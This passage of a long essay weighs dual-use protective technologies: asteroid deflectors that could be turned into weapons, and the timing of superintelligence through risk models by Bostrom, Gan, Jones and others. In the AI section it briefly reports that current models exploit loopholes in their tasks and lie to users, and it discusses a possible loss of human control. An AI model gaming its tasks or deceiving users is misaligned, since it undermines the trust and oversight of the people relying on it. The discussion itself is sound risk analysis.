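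A self-inflicted end could be less bad than a natural one. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would die out without violence. Equivalence theorists would see little or nothing to regret, as long as the last generation did not suffer. Further-loss theorists would still regret it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that, for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

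These disagreements affect how much anyone has to do. Knutsson (2022) argues that it is acceptable for people who think extinction would be less bad than continued existence, or that other problems matter more, to campaign openly to move money from preventing extinction to, say, preventing extreme violence today. That seems right for ordinary budget decisions, where people with different values have to share limited funds. Knutsson's argument would not excuse an official who had accepted the job of watching for asteroids and then kept quiet about one, because letting billions of people die against their will is wrong on every view that Torres describes, apart from that of a violent fringe.

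## Deciding whether to build a protection that could itself destroy

A machine that can deflect an asteroid from the Earth could also steer a harmless one into it. Anyone deciding whether to build it has to weigh an omission, failing to stop an impact that people could have prevented, against an act, using the machine to cause one. Analysts call a technology dual-use if it can both protect and destroy. Asteroid deflection is an unusually clear example because astronomers can estimate the natural danger from craters and orbits, so only the danger of misuse has to be guessed.

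### Survey now, build later

Writers have discussed asteroids as weapons since at least the early 1960s. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) used the idea to argue about when to build a defence. They estimated that the smallest asteroid that would cause a global catastrophe is about 1.5 kilometres across. It would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, stop agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Impacts like this happen roughly once in 500,000 years, so the chance of one in any given century is about 1 in 5,000. Such an impact would threaten civilisation, but an asteroid that killed everyone would probably have to be much larger, and larger asteroids are rarer.

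Sagan and Ostro considered pushing a large asteroid aside with nuclear explosions of up to 20 megatons each, set off above its surface. One big explosion might break the asteroid apart, so a careful operator would use several smaller ones and measure the orbit after each.

An attacker could use the same equipment to turn a near miss into a hit. Sagan, Ostro and two colleagues calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons would be enough to send the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth in 2070. The largest bomb ever tested yielded about 50 megatons. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre across whose orbits cross the Earth's, and only about one of these per century would pass close enough to use. But they expected to find some 2,000, and an attacker with a catalogue of them all would have a suitable asteroid every few years. Sagan and Ostro knew of no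 other way to destroy civilisation with a handful of nuclear weapons. They feared a dictator like Hitler, who ordered the destruction of his own country in 1945, as well as religious fanatics and careless technicians.

A thorough survey would probably reveal a dangerous asteroid many decades before it struck, leaving time to build a deflector. They therefore supported a survey that would find more than 95 per cent of the large asteroids within 30 years for about $300 million, but wanted to postpone building the deflector until astronomers had found an asteroid that needed deflecting. By then the technology might also be cheaper and safer.

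### The rule

Their reasoning can be written as a rule. Let

- *p* be the natural risk of a catastrophic impact per century;
- *e₁* be the share of that risk that people remove if they build a deflector now;
- *e₂* be the share that they remove if they wait until they find a threatening asteroid;
- *m* be the risk of misuse that building now adds, compared with waiting.

The total risk is *p(1 − e₁) + m* if people build now and *p(1 − e₂)* if they wait. Building now is safer only if

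*p × (e₁ − e₂) > m*

With *p* at 1 in 5,000, suppose for illustration that building now would remove an extra tenth of the risk. Building now would then reduce the total risk only if misuse added less than 1 in 50,000 per century. If ten states each held a deflector for that century, each state's chance of causing a catastrophe with it would have to average less than 1 in 500,000.

The gap *e₁ − e₂* is easy to overestimate. A deflector does nothing against an asteroid that nobody has seen, and if the warning comes decades ahead, a deflector built later works just as well. The gap therefore covers only asteroids that people would discover too late to build a deflector but early enough to use an existing one. If a good survey shrinks the gap to a hundredth of its size, the chance of misuse has to stay below 1 in 500,000.

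Nobody knows *m*. Sagan and Ostro thought it was probably much higher than the natural risk but gave no figure. The rule also works only if *p* and *m* measure the same harm, so the chance that nature destroys civilisation shouldn't be compared with the chance that an attacker destroys a city. It also leaves out the deflector's price. Sagan and Ostro calculated that impacts kill about 3,000 people a year on average over the very long run, while tobacco was then killing about 3 million a year. Even a deflector that nobody could misuse might therefore not be worth the money, unless the loss of a whole civilisation counts for more than its death toll.

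### Comets

The argument for waiting fails if the warning is short. Long-period comets fall towards the Sun from far beyond the outermost planet, and Sagan and Ostro expected only a few months' notice of a collision. Gas and dust also hide a comet's solid core, which makes its path harder to predict. Nobody could build a deflector in a few months, so *e₂* is zero. Sagan and Ostro estimated that comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious danger.

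| Case | Natural risk per century | Extra share removed by building now | Misuse must add less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| All impacts, illustrative gap | 1 in 5,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 50,000 |
| All impacts, good survey | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Comets, if they are a quarter of the danger | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Comets, if they are 1 per cent of the danger | 1 in 500,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

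The figure of 0.5 is based on the assumption that a deflector kept ready would stop half of all threatening comets. If it did, and if comets made up a quarter of the danger, they alone would justify more risk of misuse than the first row allows. But the assumption is generous, since Sagan and Ostro thought an adequate defence against comets would probably cost more than civilisation could afford. In 2003 a NASA study team also put comets' share of the danger much lower, at about 1 per cent. And a system that could launch within weeks would need nuclear weapons and rockets standing by, the arrangement most open to misuse.

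The warning may sometimes be longer than a few months. Astronomers discovered the comet Siding Spring in January 2013, 21 months before it passed close to Mars. That is still very little time to design, build and launch a spacecraft, let alone get it to a comet early enough to help.

### Why an asteroid is a poor weapon

The most detailed reply to Sagan and Ostro is *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, written for Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. Its main argument is that an attacker needs much better tracking and steering than a defender, because the attacker has to hit one small target while the defender only has to make the asteroid miss the Earth. Sagan and Ostro had conceded that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one, but not by orders of magnitude.

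Asteroids also have practical disadvantages as weapons. An attacker has to wait for a suitable one, can use it only once, and may ruin their own country's climate along with the enemy's. A 2002 RAND study, quoted by Founders Pledge, found that even a small asteroid would take months at best to arrive after the decision to use it. This delay makes the threat of little use in a crisis and gives the enemy time to deflect the asteroid.

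A few people might want to kill everyone and be willing to wait for an asteroid to hit. Founders Pledge argues that anyone able to move a large asteroid could acquire simpler weapons, and that contagious diseases would be far cheaper. This matters for the rule because *m* includes only the risk that a deflector adds. If a cult would otherwise have used a virus, the ability to redirect an asteroid adds little to the danger.

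These arguments are persuasive about deliberate attacks by states but weaker in two other respects. Defenders can push an asteroid back only if they have a deflector, or time to build one, and somebody notices the change of course. Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?* points out that surveys concentrate on finding new objects rather than rechecking the roughly 30,000 already catalogued. Astronomers see many of those again in passing, but an attacker could choose one that would be out of sight for years.

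The reply also covers accidents less fully. When engineers push an incoming asteroid, its predicted point of impact moves across the Earth's surface before moving off the planet. If the push is too weak, the asteroid lands in a country that was never in danger. By the distinction described earlier, the engineers would have allowed the original deaths by doing nothing, but they would have caused the new ones, and the second country might treat the attempt as an attack. Founders Pledge considers a related danger, in which a doomsday cult hacks and disables a deflection mission while an asteroid is on its way.

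Founders Pledge expects the danger of asteroid weapons to grow if people settle other planets, because miners might move asteroids routinely and settlers on Mars could strike the Earth without damaging their own climate. But it also expects such a civilisation to have better weapons than asteroids. Its low estimate of the danger therefore applies to the near future, and it gives reasons to think *m* is small without showing that *m* is below any particular number.

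### Planetary defence at the end of 2026

Astronomers have largely carried out the survey that Sagan and Ostro wanted. They have found more than 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which turned out to number about 900 rather than 2,000. None of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. If the undiscovered 5 per cent carry 5 per cent of the original risk, *p* for asteroids has fallen from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. With the same illustrative gap of a tenth, the chance of misuse would now have to stay below 1 in a million per century. The survey weakened the case for keeping a large deflector ready because it showed that most of the danger people had reason to fear this century did not exist.

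Astronomers have found a much lower share of smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city or a region. By 2025 they had found somewhat under half of those more than 140 metres across, although the US Congress had asked NASA to find 90 per cent by 2020. Searching towards the Sun is also difficult with telescopes on the ground. NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) describes progress on an infrared space telescope designed to look there, whose sunshade arrived in Colorado ahead of schedule in May 2026. NASA has said it will launch the telescope no earlier than September 2027.

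The asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in December 2024, tested the warning system. On 27 January 2025 its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 passed 1 per cent. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The chance peaked at 3.1 per cent, the highest ever recorded for a possible collision, and fell to zero within months. A 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon remained until February 2026, when observations from the James Webb telescope ruled it out, according to Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals* (2026). *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) estimates that the asteroid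 is about 61 metres wide and rules out a collision with either body for at least a century.

It was normal for the odds of a collision to rise before they fell. Early measurements can only place the asteroid somewhere along a long stretch of space on the day, and the chance of a collision is roughly the Earth's share of that stretch. As better measurements shorten the stretch, the chance rises while the Earth is still inside it and drops to zero once the Earth is outside. Sagan and Ostro had worried that thousands of near misses would frighten the public into demanding deflectors against threats that did not exist. In this case the public saw the odds rise and governments kept watching the asteroid. That was the right response, because the danger was always about 97 per cent likely to disappear.

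Deflection has now been tested as well as calculated. On 26 September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft, which weighed about half a tonne, hit the asteroid Dimorphos at roughly 6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, so the impact could change this small orbit without greatly altering the pair's path around the Sun. The impact cut 33 minutes from an orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, 2026). This was far more than scientists had predicted, because the flying debris gave the asteroid an additional push.

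In November 2026 the European Space Agency released the first close images from Hera, a spacecraft it had sent to inspect the result of a deliberate collision with the asteroid Dimorphos. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes a crater that spans the width of Dimorphos and has flattened one side. The asteroid is now tumbling, and hundreds of boulders surround it and its companion asteroid. Scientists had debated whether the impact had made a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or left it as it was. Hera will next measure the mass of Dimorphos, which scientists need to work out how much momentum the collision transferred.

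The surprise supports Founders Pledge's point about aiming. A defender benefits if an asteroid moves further than expected, but an attacker would miss the target. Hera's measurements will make deflections more predictable, though, which helps both defenders and attackers.

DART also shows that "building now" covers a range of choices. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres across is about ten times as wide as Dimorphos and about a thousand times as heavy, so the same collision would change its speed about a thousandth as much. A small impactor can therefore protect cities without giving anyone the power to end civilisation. Tests like DART's also help people who prefer to wait, because engineers learn how asteroids respond and could build a larger deflector faster if astronomers found a threat. In the rule, this raises *e₂* while adding very little to *m*.

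### Precaution against both dangers

Researchers can calculate one side of the comparison for asteroids, but neither side for most dual-use technologies. Philosophers have proposed general principles for deciding under such uncertainty.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when humanity's future is at stake, people should give the bad forecast priority over the good one. He reasoned that evolution can tolerate mistakes because it proceeds by small steps, while modern technology takes steps so large that one mistake might be final. He added that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Jonas thought a statesman may risk his nation's existence to save it from destruction, but not to make it more splendid, and that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

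Governments adopted a milder idea in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. This is the usual statement of the precautionary principle for the environment. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a stricter version in *The Precautionary Principle*. If an action is suspected of risking severe harm to the public, those who propose it must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

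The two versions can support opposite decisions about an asteroid deflector. Someone could use the Rio wording to argue that uncertainty about asteroids is no excuse for delaying it, or the strict version to argue that nobody may build it until its safety is beyond doubt.

Taleb and colleagues restrict their principle to "ruin", meaning losses from which a whole system cannot recover. They would apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but not to small-scale nuclear power, where they expect accidents to stay local. They argue that somebody who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin may think it reasonable to accept the next one too. After 1,000 such risks the chance of ruin is about 10 per cent, and after 10,000 it is 63 per cent. They also argue that ruin is infinitely bad, so no finite benefit can make up for any chance of it.

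The argument from infinity fails here for the same reason Schell's did, because there is some chance of ruin whether or not people build the deflector. Taleb and colleagues advise people to change their options until none of them can end in ruin, but here there may be no option without that risk.

The argument from repetition is better, because it uses ordinary probabilities. But it applies equally to doing nothing, since natural risk also adds up over the centuries. Repeated risks also don't have to end in disaster if people make each one smaller than the last. If the first risk is 1 in 10,000 and every later one is half the previous one, the total never exceeds 1 in 5,000. The argument is therefore a reason to keep reducing the danger, which requires learning something new.

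That is close to the view of the physicist David Deutsch. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls the precautionary principle "blind pessimism", because it means avoiding everything that people don't know to be safe. He holds that civilisations have fallen because they did not know enough to solve their problems, so a society that slows the growth of knowledge makes itself easier to destroy. Forrester's *Criticising Taleb’s Precautionary Principle Paper* uses this argument against Taleb. Forrester argues that caution about everything new assumes that present knowledge is basically sound, when it may already contain a fatal mistake. He points out that evolution produced the Black Death without genetic engineering, and thinks people should learn to manipulate genes partly to stop the next such disaster.

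Deutsch is right that choosing to stand still also carries risks. But when past civilisations fell, others survived and could learn from them, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to learn. Forrester's argument about fallibility also applies to new technologies, since an invention can contain a fatal mistake as easily as a tradition can. Knowing where the asteroids are and knowing how to steer them are also separate kinds of knowledge, and a society can pursue one faster than the other.

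How much weight Deutsch's argument deserves depends on the dangers people would face while waiting. The survival record described earlier suggests that natural dangers are small, so waiting a century to guard against them adds little risk. Waiting is riskier when the new technology would protect people from something they have already made, such as nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

The asteroid Apophis shows how precaution can justify several courses of action at once. It will pass safely about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth on 13 April 2029, and the European Space Agency plans to study it with a mission called Ramses, as ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026) reports. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (Boley and Byers, 2021) uses Apophis as a thought experiment. If an asteroid passed through one of the small regions near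 the Earth known as keyholes, the planet's gravity would bend its path into a collision years later. A spacecraft that accidentally struck Apophis before the flyby might, in principle, push it towards a keyhole. Boley and Byers see this as a reason to coordinate such missions and sometimes to limit them.

Boley and Byers also see a precautionary reason for moving some asteroids that pose no present threat into safer orbits. A spacecraft of about a tonne could hover beside the asteroid and pull it with its own slight gravity. In a year this would change the asteroid's speed by about three hundredths of a millimetre per second, which may be enough if done well before a close approach. But if the spacecraft failed halfway, it could leave the asteroid in a keyhole, so precaution is also a reason not to move it. They say that Apophis does not need to be moved, and they recommend moving an asteroid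 only after independent scientific review and broad international agreement.

When building and waiting could both be fatal, people can't choose between them just by being careful. Where they can estimate the two risks even roughly, they should follow the rule and choose the option with the smaller total risk. Where they can't, it makes sense to ask which choice they could reverse. Someone who waits can still build later, as long as the warning is longer than the time needed to build. Someone who builds can dismantle the machine but, as Schell saw with nuclear weapons, cannot make people forget how it works. That favours waiting in the case of large asteroids but not comets, because people would see a comet too late to start building.

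### Developing protective technologies first

Between building everything and building nothing, people can try to control the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom recommended this in his 2002 paper, suggesting that societies slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others. For planetary defence, the order might run roughly as follows:

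| Measure | What it protects against | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey telescopes | Surprise by an asteroid | An attacker learns which asteroids pass close to the Earth |
| Rechecking known orbits | An asteroid that someone has secretly diverted | Hardly at all |
| Stored food | Failed harvests after an impact, an eruption or a nuclear war | Hardly at all |
| Small impactors | Asteroids that could destroy a city or region | By diverting small asteroids, with poor aim |
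| Large nuclear deflectors kept ready | Large asteroids and perhaps comets | By diverting an asteroid that could end civilisation |

Stored food is the most attractive measure on this list for anyone worried about comets, because it helps even if nobody can stop the impact. Its *m* is close to zero, so the rule favours it if it reduces the risk at all. The only objection is cost, which is a serious one because the world's grain stocks would last about four months and dust from a large impact could spoil harvests for longer.

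It can be hard to tell whether a technology is protective. Some virologists make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory to prepare for natural ones. Ord put the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 per century. If the research removed a tenth of that, accidents and misuse would have to add less than 1 in 100,000 for it to reduce the overall risk. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, so the research would have to account for less than about 1/3,300 of that risk. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production protect against both natural and engineered diseases and are much less useful to an attacker.

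A defence can also alarm people it was never meant to harm. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against missiles. Each had reason to fear that a good enough shield would let the other strike first and survive the retaliation. Such a shield would have harmed nobody by itself, but it would have made existing weapons more tempting to use.

No one can be sure of developing protection before the dangerous technology arrives. A discovery may make defence and attack possible at once, and a rival may not agree to wait. Developing protection first works best when the protective step is useful by itself and does not require the dangerous one, as asteroid surveys are useful without deflectors. It works less well when researchers must create the threat before they can study it, as with mirror bacteria.

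The size of *m* also depends on who controls the technology. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together 18 space agencies to plan for asteroid threats, but Boley and Byers point out that it cannot forbid a mission, even by its own members. They want regulators to consult it before licensing private missions, and suggest that the UN Security Council could require states to do the same. Sagan and Ostro thought in 1994 that giving the United Nations sole control of deflection was wildly unrealistic. Joint operation by several states would be more modest and would still make secret misuse harder, because a partner planning it would have to hide it from the rest. But if the partnership broke up, whoever kept the equipment could still misuse it.

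## Deciding whether to build, delay or refrain: advanced AI

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Like an asteroid deflector, it could protect humanity or destroy it, but we have no evidence comparable to craters and orbits from which to estimate either chance. Its supporters also expect benefits far beyond protection, including cures for most diseases.

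Advanced AI could lead to self-inflicted extinction through both an act and an omission. People fear that we will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, having left the problem of control unsolved after decades of warnings. Some people say that never building it would be a fatal omission too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) answers the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since age and disease will kill all of us.

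This answer uses "everyone dies" in a different sense. Without superintelligence, people now alive would die one by one, but their descendants would carry on the species. Refusing to build it would lead to extinction only if some other danger was going to wipe out humanity and only superintelligence could prevent it. Much of the dispute over timing is about how to weigh the deaths of people now alive against the end of the species.

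### Seventy-five years of warnings

The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Later that year 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm. The strongest of these warnings is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. They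 want a worldwide ban, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Turing and Wiener were reasoning about machines that did not exist, so their warnings justified research but hardly a ban. The evidence is better now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody writes the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can reliably read from them why a system did something, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Current models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. This shows that developers do not fully control today's systems, but not that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky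 and Soares think that outcome is almost certain, while most surveyed researchers do not.

Advanced AI passes two of the four checks for foreseeable dangers, evidence and reach, because the people able to act have signed the warnings themselves. The checks on remedy and time are harder, because refraining works only if enough rivals also refrain, and nobody knows how long a solution would take.

### How long to wait

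Building advanced AI and refraining both carry some risk of extinction, so the precautionary arguments described earlier cannot settle whether to build it. It is more useful to distinguish two kinds of risk. Background risk is the danger that continues for as long as nothing changes, such as the yearly chance of a fatal engineered pandemic. Transition risk is the one-off danger of launching a superintelligence. Waiting lets background risk accumulate, but it may lower transition risk if researchers use the time well.

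Binder set out a minimal version of this trade-off in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). Let *b* be the background risk per year and *p(t)* the risk of launching in year *t*. If a successful launch would end the background risk, humanity's chance of survival is

*P(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t))*

It pays to wait as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing proportionally faster than *b*. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal:

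*−p′(t) ÷ (1 − p(t)) = b*

where *−p′(t)* is the speed at which the launch risk is falling. Suppose that launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 82 per cent, a proportional gain of 2.5 per cent, which is far more than the background risk is likely to cost. Later years bring smaller gains, because there is less risk left to remove.

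| Background risk per year | Best time to launch | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | After 51 years | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | After 29 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | After 8 years | 8.7% |

Ord's estimates for all dangers except AI add up to roughly 0.1 per cent a year, the rate in the middle row. At that rate, waiting 29 years would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 96 per cent.

Never launching is a poor choice in this model because a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year would leave only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. But this result depends on assuming that superintelligence would end all the other dangers and that nothing else could. If better vaccines and arms control cut the background risk to a tenth of that level, the best delay would grow from 29 years to 51. The model also assumes steady progress in safety. If research made no progress, there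 would be no benefit in waiting, and the choice would be between launching immediately and never launching.

### Growth and risk

Economists have asked how much danger a society should accept in return for becoming richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance every year of killing everyone. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. It should keep the AI running as long as

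*growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life*

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with a value of six, so at first the danger costs 6 per cent a year and the growth is worth 10 per cent. As people get richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive. They should stop when the value of a year of life reaches ten.

How soon that happens depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its appeal. If people welcome every doubling of consumption equally, however rich they already are, they should run the AI for 40 years and accept about a one in three chance of extinction. If the appeal fades faster, in a way that economists consider equally plausible, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. Nobody knows how people would feel about being fifty times richer, so a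 government cannot use the model to choose between these answers. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because they would then be risking lives to gain longer lives rather than more goods. His least realistic assumption is that the AI can be switched off, since people fear a system they could not switch off.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, mentioned earlier, suggests that if greater wealth would end the time of perils, faster growth may improve humanity's chance of survival by shortening that period. His later work with Philip Trammell separates risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with each advance, as does Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Suppose that an AI system carries a 1 per cent risk for each month of use, and that building its successor carries a one-off risk of 5 per cent. Taking twelve months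 to build the successor instead of six adds about 6 per cent to the risk from use and does not reduce the one-off risk. Slowing down therefore increases the total risk unless people use the extra months to reduce one of the two risks.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied what a regulator could promise. It could promise to keep the risk of catastrophe in any month below a ceiling. It could also promise a deadline, so that caution never delays progress long enough for a rival country to take the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

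Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its example, a developer going at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, not necessarily extinction. The closest rival would need about a year to catch up, so development can take 30 months at most. Gan sets the ceiling at just under 5 per cent a month for the whole industry.

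Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If they used every available chip for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

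Gan also describes a schedule that would work, in which the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research and then follows its original development plan a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the original plan needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as assumed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have had in the first two years.

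As Gan says, these figures follow from one group's judgements and are not estimates. The model also assumes that the company obeys, that the rival does not react, and that the danger is over once the final system exists. Its most useful result is that a government that cannot rule out slow progress in safety research should decide in advance whether it would rather exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline. This result does not depend much on the exact numbers.

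### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1 per cent of it. Cutting existential risk by a single percentage point could therefore justify a delay that long. The argument gives future people the same weight as people alive today. Bostrom noted at the time that utilitarians who count only existing people should accept only a modified version.

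In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out what follows if only existing people count. He leaves future generations for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether we live in a simulation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and points out that 170,000 people die every day.

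He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, they could expect 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*, or *x < 97%*

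The general condition is

*x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)*

where *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years, taking life expectancy from 40 to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent. If those years were also twice as good, it would be 67 per cent.

Nobody should read 97 per cent as the risk Bostrom would accept today, because people can also wait. If the launch risk starts at *p₀* and research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay is

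*t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]*

and people should launch at once if this comes out negative. With 40 and 1,400 years, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk of launching today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
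| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Delays are short when research is very fast, because the work is soon finished. They are also often short when research is very slow, because waiting gains little.

In the earlier example, the risk also started at 20 per cent and fell by a tenth a year. The best delay for the survival of the species was 29 years, which left a risk of 0.9 per cent. Bostrom's formula gives a delay of eight months, which leaves a risk of 19 per cent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the background risk, which is perhaps 0.1 per cent a year for the species but 2.5 per cent a year for a person with 40 years to live. At the higher rate, about half of the people now alive would die during a 29-year wait.

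However, assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is about 62 million (170,000 a day), because most people are still decades from old age. With the actual rate of about 0.8 per cent, the same formula gives a delay of about eleven years instead of eight months. The right delay is probably somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, someone who cares only about existing people has reason to accept a longer delay than the simple model suggests.

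Bostrom adds several factors that affect how long to wait. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, since most of the extra years of life lie far ahead, but they should hurry if life after the launch would be much better than life now. People who value their first extra decades more than their last should also be more cautious. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests priority favours an earlier launch. An effective treatment for ageing would favour a later one, because fewer people would die during the wait.

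He also expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then test the system itself instead of guessing about it. The easiest gains would come within weeks or months, and progress would slow after a year or so. In many of his scenarios it is therefore best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal danger and developers are willing to act on a bad result, they should let the results set the date, launching early when a system keeps passing and late when it keeps failing.

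A badly designed pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If it exempts the military, it may push research towards weapons and secrecy. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, progress may be dangerously sudden when the pause ends. Enforcing the pause might require an oppressive state, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

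### Consent and future people

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom one of the greatest influences on his thinking about AI but rejects the approach of Bostrom's paper almost entirely. He accepts that Bostrom openly restricts his analysis to existing people, but thinks an author is still responsible for choosing to publish that half of the analysis first, since policymakers might take it as advice. He also argues that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want humanity to continue after them, and a calculation that omits this does not represent their interests. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in return for even a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030.

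This last point is a guess about public opinion, but polls give it some support. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that 64 per cent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and employs two of the paper's authors, but the paper says a Reuters/Ipsos poll had consistent results.

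Häggström also objects that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be risking everyone's life, including those of healthy children, without theirs. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he does not demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom does not discuss consent. A defender could reply that a dying patient who would gladly take the gamble never consented to the delay. But a company that waits leaves this patient with a disease it did not cause, whereas one that launches may kill people who refused to take part. On the usual view of doing and allowing harm, launching needs a much stronger justification than waiting.

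Bostrom's method also deals poorly with how gains and losses are distributed. He notes that *x* could stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Killing 97 people out of 100 and giving the other three 1,400 years each would produce 4,200 years of life, more than the 4,000 that all hundred would otherwise have had, but hardly anyone would accept that trade. His main case is less objectionable because everyone runs the same risk, but a 20-year-old still has much more to lose than an 85-year-old.

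### Whether governments could agree to wait

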